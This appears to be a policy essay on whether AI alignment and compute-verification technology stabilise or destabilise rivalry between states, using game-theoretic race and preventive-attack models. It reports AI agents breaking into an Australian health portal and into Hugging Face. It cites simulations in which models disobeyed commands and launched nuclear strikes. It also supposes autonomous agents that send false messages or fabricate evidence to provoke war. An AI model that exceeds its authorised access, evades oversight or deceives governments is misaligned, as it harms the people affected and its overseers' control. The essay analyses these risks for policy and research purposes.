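Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. Like DNA screening, alignment in one country protects other countries from that country's mistakes. A government has little to gain from a rival losing control of its AI, but alignment could also hurt it a lot by making that AI do exactly what the rival orders. Whether the government should see alignment as stabilizing or destabilizing depends on whether it has more reason to fear the rival's AI running out of control or following orders.

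### Accidents that look like attacks

In September 2026 Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics a few months earlier. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of its kind. The agent found nothing more sensitive than aggregate figures and file names. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

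Australian security agencies hadn't noticed the intrusion when OpenAI reported it on 10 September in an email to a department's general address. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them 12 days later. Australia is an American ally, and nobody there suspected an attack. A Chinese officer who found an American AI agent in a military network during a crisis over Taiwan might not wait 12 days for an explanation. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the Australian case raised the prospect, for the first time, of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them.

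By a leading developer's own account, then, alignment is still unreliable in late 2026. In the month of the disclosure, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases where its models act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also came from OpenAI's tests.

Strategists call a nuclear war catalytic if a third party provokes it between two nuclear-armed states. They usually have in mind a small state, an ally or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) adds an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and keeps running without human help. The agent might send false messages between the two governments or pay a local militia to start fighting along a disputed border. It could also pose as an online analyst with a perfect record, then publish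 fabricated evidence that one side has moved its warheads. It might have a motive to provoke a crisis if the two states were trying to regulate the datacenters it ran on.

Most of these scenarios require an agent far more independent than any publicly known. In the most plausible one, which requires much less independence, an agent with some ordinary goal gets into a sensitive system during a crisis, and a frightened government concludes that its enemy sent the agent.

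Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is preparing an attack, and then finds an intruder in its military network. A rival preparing an attack would break in 90 percent of the time, while one with no such plans would do so 10 percent of the time, for ordinary spying. Finding the intruder then raises the estimate to 50 percent. But if stray AI agents are common enough that a peaceful rival's systems would break in 30 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to only 25 percent. A government that would strike at 40 percent should wait in this case, but it will strike if it doesn't know how common stray agents are.

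Better alignment makes scares caused by stray AI agents rarer, but it also makes each remaining intrusion look more deliberate, because a state whose AI is known to follow orders can't plausibly blame a stray agent. So alignment helps most while governments underestimate how often accidents happen. A government that already allows for them gains less and still needs a quick way to ask the other side what happened.

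Alignment also weakens one of the two motives for sabotage under MAIM, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. A state that trusted its rival's alignment work would still have the other motive, the fear of being dominated.

### Reliability leads to wider use

Armed forces have good reason to keep unpredictable software away from weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that current safety methods can't guarantee that frontier models will behave reliably in military use. They cite simulations in which language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Defense contractors have nevertheless formed partnerships with leading AI companies. If developers made the models follow commands reliably, generals would have one less reason to keep them away from weapons.

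Wider use can cancel out an improvement in reliability. Suppose an army runs 10 AI systems, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a serious unauthorized act. It can expect one such act every ten years. If better alignment cuts the chance to 0.1 percent per system and the army responds by running 200 systems, it can expect one every five years, twice as often as before.

This argument assumes that unreliability keeps AI out of weapons, but governments don't always wait for reliability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish, but he feared that an order from Washington would come too late. A government with the same fear might deploy unreliable AI, and its rivals would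 then be worse off than if the AI were reliable. Reliability does the most harm where it leads a cautious government to automate something it would otherwise have left to people, such as part of a nuclear command system.

### An advantage that its owner can use

A lead in AI gives a state a decisive advantage only if the AI does what the state wants. Alignment might therefore frighten a rival, because it makes the lead usable. Whether it does depends on what would have happened without alignment.

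Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader's AI escaped control, 60 if the AI worked and gave the leader a decisive advantage, and nothing if it proved too unreliable to use.

| | Too unreliable to use | Escapes control | Works as intended | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly aligned AI, if it is mostly useless | 60% | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| Poorly aligned AI, if it is mostly dangerous | 10% | 60% | 30% | 78 |
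| Well-aligned AI | 10% | 2% | 88% | 55 |

If poorly aligned AI is mostly useless, alignment raises the rival's expected loss from 32 to 55 and gives it more reason to attack, but if poorly aligned AI is mostly dangerous, alignment lowers the loss from 78 to 55. The argument that alignment encourages attack is therefore most convincing to people who doubt that AI could escape control, and these people are often the least worried about alignment.

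The rival's opinion of the leader matters too. A government that considered foreign domination as bad as a worldwide disaster would put its loss at 100 in both cases. The three expected losses would then be 40, 90 and 90, so alignment would never reassure it. A close ally of the leader might put the loss from the leader's success near zero and so welcome any improvement in alignment.

### Whether fear of disaster slows a race

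Some of the restraint in the AI race may come from fear that the technology will get out of control. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. If alignment removed the danger, competitors might no longer want to slow down.

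*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

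If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at this value of s.

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. Openness can also increase the danger in the model. If the two original teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because close competitors cut safety to get ahead.

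Alignment research could calm the race by reducing how much precautions set a team back. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half as much, the two original teams would both choose full safety, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

Alignment research could also make speed less dangerous, but competition might then cancel the benefit. Suppose two developers each choose a speed, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. Each unit of the winner's speed adds 1 percentage point to the chance that it causes a disaster, and a developer gains only if it wins safely. Both settle on a speed of about 33, which makes the chance of disaster about 33 percent, because either could gain by going a little faster until the added danger outweighs the better odds of winning.

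A breakthrough then halves the danger to half a point per unit of speed. If both developers stayed at 33, the chance of disaster would fall to 17 percent, and each would have a 42 percent chance of winning safely. But a developer that sped up to 50 while the other stayed at 33 would win 60 percent of the time. Its chance of disaster would be 25 percent, so its chance of winning safely would be 45 percent, up from 42. Both developers therefore speed up, and they settle at about 67. The added speed cancels the whole safety gain, so the chance of disaster is 33 percent again, and each has only a 33 percent chance of winning safely.

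The outcome changes if something limits their speed.

| Fastest speed possible | Chance of disaster before the breakthrough | Chance of disaster after it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 33% | 25% |
| 30 | 30% | 15% |

The limit could come from a chip shortage or an agreement. Without a limit, better alignment in this example leaves the danger of disaster unchanged but doubles the speed of the race. Governments then have half as long to react to each other, which reduces arms-race stability even if no AI ever escapes control.

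Robert Trager and four co-authors studied this trade-off in a 2022 working paper. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation's explanation of their model, reports that competition can erase the entire benefit of a safety discovery. Counterintuitively, it also reports that safety research helps most when companies are reckless, because a company already going as fast as it can cannot respond to safer technology by speeding up. A cautious company can, so only a large improvement is sure to make it safer.

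Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase the total danger in practice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such an increase happens more easily, because states choose between distinct versions of a technology and an improvement can lead them to choose a more dangerous one. In one example with fairly low enmity, both the leader and the follower deploy the most powerful version they can whenever each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader also holds back while it is ahead. An improvement that cuts the chance from 18 to 16 percent makes the race more dangerous, but a cut to nearly zero would make it much safer. Safety improvements are more likely to help among bitter enemies, since those states would take the risk anyway.

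The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach conclusions that support each side. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company facing a low risk of disaster keeps developing whatever its competitor does, while one facing a high risk prefers to stop if the other stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Disaster is possible only when the leading company is above the threshold. If exceeding it isn't very dangerous, both companies race. But the faster the threshold rises, the easier it is for them to agree on a safe pace, because they give up less by keeping to it. Alignment research that raises the threshold therefore encourages restraint, while research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold encourages racing.

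All these models assume that developers weigh the danger sensibly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether human players' choice between safe and unsafe development depended mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, the results point to position, with falling behind pushing players toward unsafe development. If real developers behave the same way, fear of disaster restrains those who are behind less than the models suggest, so alignment would remove less restraint than critics expect.

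The argument from shared fear is also a poor reason to neglect alignment, because the fear restrains companies only if the danger is real, and frightened companies may race anyway. It better supports combining alignment research with a limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the two in a model of three competing companies that begins with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate. Making every company raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the share they use to make AI more capable lowers it to 4.1 percent. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects it won't slow the race, because each company still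 gains as much by going faster.

### Different kinds of alignment work

"Alignment" covers several kinds of work, and they affect a rival differently.

| Aim of the work | Effect on accidents | Effect on the rival's fear of deliberate use |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing actions that nobody intended | Fewer | Little direct effect, but armed forces may use AI more widely |
| Obeying the owner | Fewer | More fear, because the owner can order an attack |
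| Refusing certain acts, whoever asks | Fewer of the worst ones | Less fear, if the rival expects the refusals to last |
| Showing outsiders how a system behaves | No direct effect | Less fear, if the system behaves well |

An agent that stopped when a website denied it access would not have broken into the Australian portal, and its restraint would not have made any foreign government less safe. Obedience has more mixed effects, because a perfectly obedient agent won't break into anything on its own initiative but will break into a rival's warning system if its government tells it to.

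A rival would have less to fear from a model that refused to help anyone disable a nuclear warning system. But the developer holds the model's weights and can train the refusal away, perhaps under government orders. Refusals therefore offer more protection against people who steal access to a model, or officials who exceed their authority, than against the government itself. Refusals could also weaken a state's deterrent if the state relied on AI to relay orders for nuclear retaliation and its rival thought the AI might refuse.

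Alignment and reliability reassure a rival only if the rival can check them. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty could measure a Soviet missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no method of examining an AI model yet produces evidence that experts would generally accept. Until one does, a rival has to judge from a system's past behavior and its owner's word. Accidents are easier to observe than intentions, so preventing them may earn some trust even without such a method.

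### Sharing safety research and the case of nuclear locks

A state serves its own interest by helping a rival avoid an accident that could start a war. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. They reduce the risk, which Eisenhower had accepted, that a junior officer would use a weapon without authority.

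*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says the exchange was possible because both countries saw the benefit and because the early locks were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that states haven't always been so willing to help. Earlier explanations stressed the political cost and the fear of spreading nuclear weapons, but his *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) argues that the technology itself also affects whether help is feasible.

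A lock makes unauthorized launches less likely. It also lets a rival that trusts it spread its weapons among more units and keep them ready to fire. One could object that this helps the rival too much, but dispersed weapons are harder to destroy, so the rival has less reason to fire them early. By the usual test, both effects are stabilizing.

Alignment is only partly like a lock on a bomb, because it can also make the system more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, improves both safety and performance. Sharing such a method could therefore make a rival's AI more capable. They also warn that the rival might gain more than the state that shares, learn secrets about other important technology, or use the joint work to plant a backdoor.

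Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against these dangers. They consider verification methods and shared safety procedures the easiest to work on together, since neither has to make AI more capable. Joint computing systems and software tools are harder because a partner can use them for other purposes. Tests of dangerous abilities are also harder, because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, the discovery that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers was as useful for building AI as for testing it.

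American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety much more than their governments do. Chinese researchers have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors in the field since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to make a narrower suggestion, that the United States may be safer avoiding technical matters and discussing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. It also notes that earlier contacts between experts can make later cooperation possible, as they did with the locks.

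*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more ambitious proposal, in which a leading state shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer as long as both states do better by keeping it. When the prize for winning is large, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. A leader that fears being overtaken also has reason to hesitate, because the discoveries it shares could help the follower catch up if the bargain fails.

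Incident reporting requires no such bargain. A government can tell its rival that an AI agent has escaped, what the agent was supposed to do and how to recognize it, while revealing little of military value. The warning could keep the rival from mistaking the agent for an attack, although a real attacker might send the same message as cover. Each government would therefore need to include enough technical detail for the other to verify its reports, and to build a record of honest reporting before a crisis.

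## Technology for verifying what a rival's AI program is doing

Verification means using technical means or inspection to check a rival's claims, such as those about an escaped AI agent, a pause between models or the size of a training run. Most writers on arms control consider it stabilizing, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing tends to plan for the worst. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws this lesson from the Cold War, when fear of a Soviet first strike persisted in American planning.

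Nuclear verification has taken two main forms. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian programs don't divert material to weapons, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. An AI agreement would probably need something like both, because inspectors would have to account for the chips and find out what they were doing.

### Finding and counting the chips

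Analysts can recognize a datacenter in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Electricity use can also reveal a site. Both methods work without the rival's cooperation, but they don't show what a datacenter is computing.

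A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip. New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but located sites holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of an agreement. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can do dangerous work, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

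Inspectors could check a chip's registered location from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how trusted servers could send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

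Whistleblowers may reveal sites that satellites would miss, and may also know what a project is for. But a small site employs few people who could talk, and a government has to consider that a rival may have sent an informant to mislead it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. The processor lets outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behavior, and designers can also have it block forbidden work. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rivals could come to trust such a device. For example, each bloc might supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.

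Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That offers some protection against a secret training cluster, which needs many compromised chips, but almost none against the theft of a model, which may need only one.

Inspectors could also check records of training runs. A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If 2 percent of the intervals were false, repeating 100 randomly chosen intervals would expose the fraud about 87 percent of the time. This method cannot detect a run that the developer never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)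 addresses the related problem of how to record all the data that enter or leave a cluster when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

Inspectors can also monitor the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current for about 23 hours. He trained a detector only on permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

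At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson also found that the detector can fail without any sign of trouble if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work it learns from.

A detector of this kind would also miss much automated AI research. Kimpson counted inference, the running of a finished model, as permitted work, and AI agents use inference to design experiments and write code.

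Human inspection is the most familiar method. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), states could begin inspecting datacenters now, though visits take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections aren't yet feasible. They would include short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware, and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

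### How close the technology is to use

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states couldn't yet verify rules about what datacenters compute but could after five years of serious effort. They based this on four pessimistic assumptions: developers could spread training over many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency, algorithms might improve rapidly, armed forces and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover even that work. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where verification would remain limited even after five years.

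*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) likewise found that states could not verify compliance with confidence until there was significant progress on the main research problems. Kimpson's experiment made progress on one of these problems, but it used one chip and a very small model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by researchers from the US, China and elsewhere, still describes the available methods as varying in maturity.

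For now, inspectors could more easily confirm that a known datacenter was switched off than find out what it was doing while it ran. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. But a shutdown is expensive, and a government that could verify compliance only that way would have trouble persuading its companies to accept an agreement. Better technology for monitoring running datacenters would let permitted work continue.

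Panda thinks political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and he expects the same for AI. Some preparation has begun anyway. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Why a better detector can make an alarm more dangerous

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a breakout, meaning that its rival is secretly violating an agreement to gain a decisive advantage. A detector catches 90 percent of breakouts. The table compares a version that gives a false alarm in 10 percent of innocent cases with one that does so in 2 percent.

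| Detector | Belief in a breakout after an alarm | Belief after silence | Innocent cases flagged, per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (no alarm possible) | 5% | 0 |
| 10% false alarms | 32% | 0.6% | 95 |
| 2% false alarms | 70% | 0.5% | 19 |

Of 1,000 cases checked, 50 would be breakouts, and each detector would flag 45 of them. The better detector would also flag 19 of the 950 innocent cases, so 45 of its 64 alarms would be real.

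Suppose the government would attack if it put the chance of a breakout above 60 percent. This is the threshold from the first example of the preventive-attack inequality, where an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. With the worse detector, the government never attacks, because even after an alarm it puts the chance of a breakout at only 32 percent. With the better detector, it can relax when there is no alarm, but it attacks after every alarm, and in 19 of every 1,000 checks it attacks a rival that isn't attempting a breakout.

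Verification therefore helps most when governments are already very frightened. A government that began with a belief of 65 percent would attack without a detector. If the better detector raised no alarm, the government's belief would fall to about 16 percent, and it would wait. Before seeing the result, a government can't expect evidence to raise or lower its belief on average, because the possible rises and falls balance out. Reassuring evidence can stop a frightened government from attacking, but a calm government would have waited anyway, so evidence can change its decision only by alarming it.

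The rival's behavior may change too. If the better detector discourages breakouts, reducing the initial chance of one from 5 percent to 1 percent, an alarm raises the government's estimate of that chance to only 31 percent, and the government waits. This is the best argument for the conventional view. But a rival that knows the government will discount alarms has less reason to fear being caught. Deterrence then depends on responses that are milder than an attack but still harm the rival.

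### Evidence that helps an attacker

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying to risk. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, no instrument had produced either one. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

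Neither three nor seven inspections could have guaranteed finding a secret test. If 100 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one of them had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but a determined opponent of the treaty could still have called either number inadequate.

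Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes weaknesses. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they do in AI datacenters. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might need to see how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how often they fail. This information would also help a saboteur choose a target or a competitor copy the design.

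Under the preventive-attack inequality, if inspection data raised the chance that an attack would work from 50 to 80 percent, the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack would fall from 60 percent to about 38 percent. A government with 50 percent suspicion would previously have waited but would now attack. Openness therefore makes an attack less likely only if it reduces suspicion by more than it lowers this threshold.

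AI could worsen the conflict between verification and secrecy. Better analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, they could infer the pace of a laboratory's experiments from a series of compliance reports. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. He sees this as a reason to work on institutions and disclosure as well as sensors.

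### Chips that a foreign government can switch off

Some flexHEG designs would require each chip to renew an operating license periodically, so an international body could stop a violator by refusing renewal. But any government that gained control of the licenses could shut down a rival's AI industry without a missile strike. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the license mechanism against another. Such a switch is dangerous because, in terms of the inequality, it gives an attack a high chance of success at a low cost.

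Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI compute, which they compare to a less explosive form of MAIM. They don't expect states to use this power often. Its purpose would be to give a state that had fallen behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

A mutual switch is stabilizing if the victim can still switch off the attacker's chips in return, because going first then gains little. But if the victim's armed forces or its own switch depend on the chips it has just lost, going first may win the conflict. Keeping the switch and all military communications on separate hardware would be safer. Licenses that took weeks to expire would also give governments time to negotiate, though a violator could use those weeks to finish its work.

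States could instead use chips that report violations but cannot block them. No foreign government could then use the reporting system to shut the chips down, but enforcement would depend on the threat of retaliation. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could also let some chips "go missing" and use them in a secret datacenter. A chip that enforced the rules by itself would still block forbidden work there.

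### When learning that a rival is close speeds up the race

Accurate information can be harmful even when it reveals no secrets or targets. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety to get ahead.

In the original, the competitor with the best performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level, always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two states and allow for luck, so that a state's chance of winning is

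1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

"Lead" is one side's performance minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98 percent chance when m is 20.

Suppose two states are in a fairly decisive race, with an m of 10 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and are so hostile that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If they know they are equally capable, both choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If they know one leads by 0.5, the leader can be more cautious, and the chance falls to 58 percent. With the largest possible gap, it is 18 percent.

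Openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on average, a race is less risky when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. This supports Sarah Kreps's case for a transparent race as long as small leads don't matter much, but less so if automated AI research can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, which is the situation that worries governments most.

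In the model, the only danger is accidents, and neither state can attack the other. A wide gap calms the race because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little reason to hurry. In reality, a wide gap may also lead the follower to sabotage the leader.

### Revealing less and agreeing on what follows an alarm

Several of these problems shrink if inspectors learn only whether a state has complied. Harack and colleagues propose a datacenter that both sides have inspected and trust. A developer would send it encrypted records, and a program approved by both sides would check them and release only the verdict. The rival would learn that a training run was below the limit but not how far below, so it would get little help in copying the model and wouldn't discover that the race was close.

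Even a verdict can reveal information, because hourly reports would show when a laboratory was busy, and a rival could combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Daley therefore wants "filterability", which means that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this is possible against a hostile government. Reporting less often would leak less but give a violator more time between checks.

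States could introduce access in phases, starting with checks that reveal little. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that enforcing export controls would test methods that later agreements could use. Inspectors might confirm where chips are before asking for records of their use. Daley also proposes that engineers from both sides test the equipment before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, which he thinks is too slow for AI.

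The most direct way to address the problem of the better detector is for states to agree on how to respond to alarms. Suppose that every alarm leads to an inspection, which confirms 90 percent of real breakouts and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent states. If the inspectors find nothing, the government's estimate of the chance of a breakout falls from 70 percent to 20 percent, well below the threshold for attack. If they find a violation, it rises to 98 percent. The government would then wrongly conclude that a breakout was confirmed in about 1 of every 1,000 checks. If it acted on the alarm alone, it would attack an innocent rival in 19 of every 1,000.

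Verification works only if the inspection ends before the breakout succeeds. If a system detects a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, it "provides information, not a warning." Governments also need a way to respond to a confirmed violation short of war, or the inspection only makes them more certain that they should attack. Daley suggests that states decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and apply penalties in steps, such as tighter inspections and then loss of market access.

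The United States and China have no such procedure for AI. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing didn't immediately say whether it would accept. An alert system would not verify anything by itself, but it would give a government someone to ask before acting on an alarm.

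### The fear that remains when everyone complies

Even perfect verification could show that a rival was obeying every rule and still pulling ahead. Aarne and Petrie warn that states could still fear a sudden shift in power under a comprehensive flexHEG agreement, even if it removed the danger of AI escaping human control. Limiting the compute states use for training wouldn't be enough, because the state with more chips could use them to find better algorithms.

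They discuss two kinds of promise that might reduce this fear. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping total compute or requiring the leader to share its models. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but forbid it to threaten other states' survival or their nuclear deterrents. The leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. A follower may insist on the balance-of-power guarantee while it can still bargain, because it may be too weak to object by the time someone invents a new way to defeat its deterrent. Verifying a sovereignty guarantee might also require monitoring the leader's entire research system.

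*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The country could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow, or use hardware that keeps its AI from acquiring certain capabilities. Some of these steps would mean that an attack damaged the country's reputation, and others would make an attack harder to carry out.

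Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in these measures. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because a new president may not share the old one's restraint and power may change the leaders who hold it. The measures probably wouldn't completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive advantage.

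But rivals are rarely so certain. Suppose a rival sees a 90 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 90 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives about a 73 percent chance of all three, which is above the 60 percent threshold for attack. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, to 70 percent, the result falls to about 57 percent, and the rival waits. The restraint doesn't have to be permanent, because a rival that expects to catch up in five years only needs to believe it will last that long.

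## Whether general-purpose AI can be classified one capability at a time

A promise not to use AI against a rival's nuclear forces assumes that governments can separate that use from everything else the same AI does. So does any verdict that calls one AI capability stabilizing and another destabilizing. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, wrote that AI was more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile or a submarine. A critic could develop this into an argument against the whole exercise:

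1. A single AI model has many capabilities.
2. These capabilities improve together, so a developer that wants one of them gets the others too.
3. Outsiders can't see which of them the owner uses.
4. A state therefore can't give up one capability and keep the rest, and its rival can't fear one without fearing them all.

Even if one model did everything, its uses could still have opposite effects. The government in the original example would lose 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so its strike threshold is 0.4. Suppose it acquires a model that can both protect command networks and find enemy missiles. Protecting the networks alone reduces the loss from being struck first to 80 and raises the threshold to 0.5. Finding the missiles alone reduces the loss from striking first to 20 and lowers the threshold to 0.2. With both uses, the threshold is 0.25, below the original 0.4,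 so the model as a whole is destabilizing. Classifying the uses separately still identifies which one to give up. The critic has to show that the government couldn't give up that use, or that its rival wouldn't believe it had done so.

### How closely capabilities rise together

A model's skills are only part of a military capability. A chatbot may know a lot about sonar, but a navy that wants to follow submarines also needs sensors, underwater drones and recordings to train on. Hickey points out in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that drones use different models from those of the leading AI companies, because a drone has limited room for a computer and can't wait for a distant datacenter to reply. The critic's first premise is most accurate for capabilities that consist almost entirely of software, such as hacking and AI research.

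Test scores support the claim that skills improve together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, compared 96 frontier models (counting different settings of the same model separately) on 12 tests that ranged from scientific knowledge to programming and paid professional work. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75 percent, for 156 models on ten tests.

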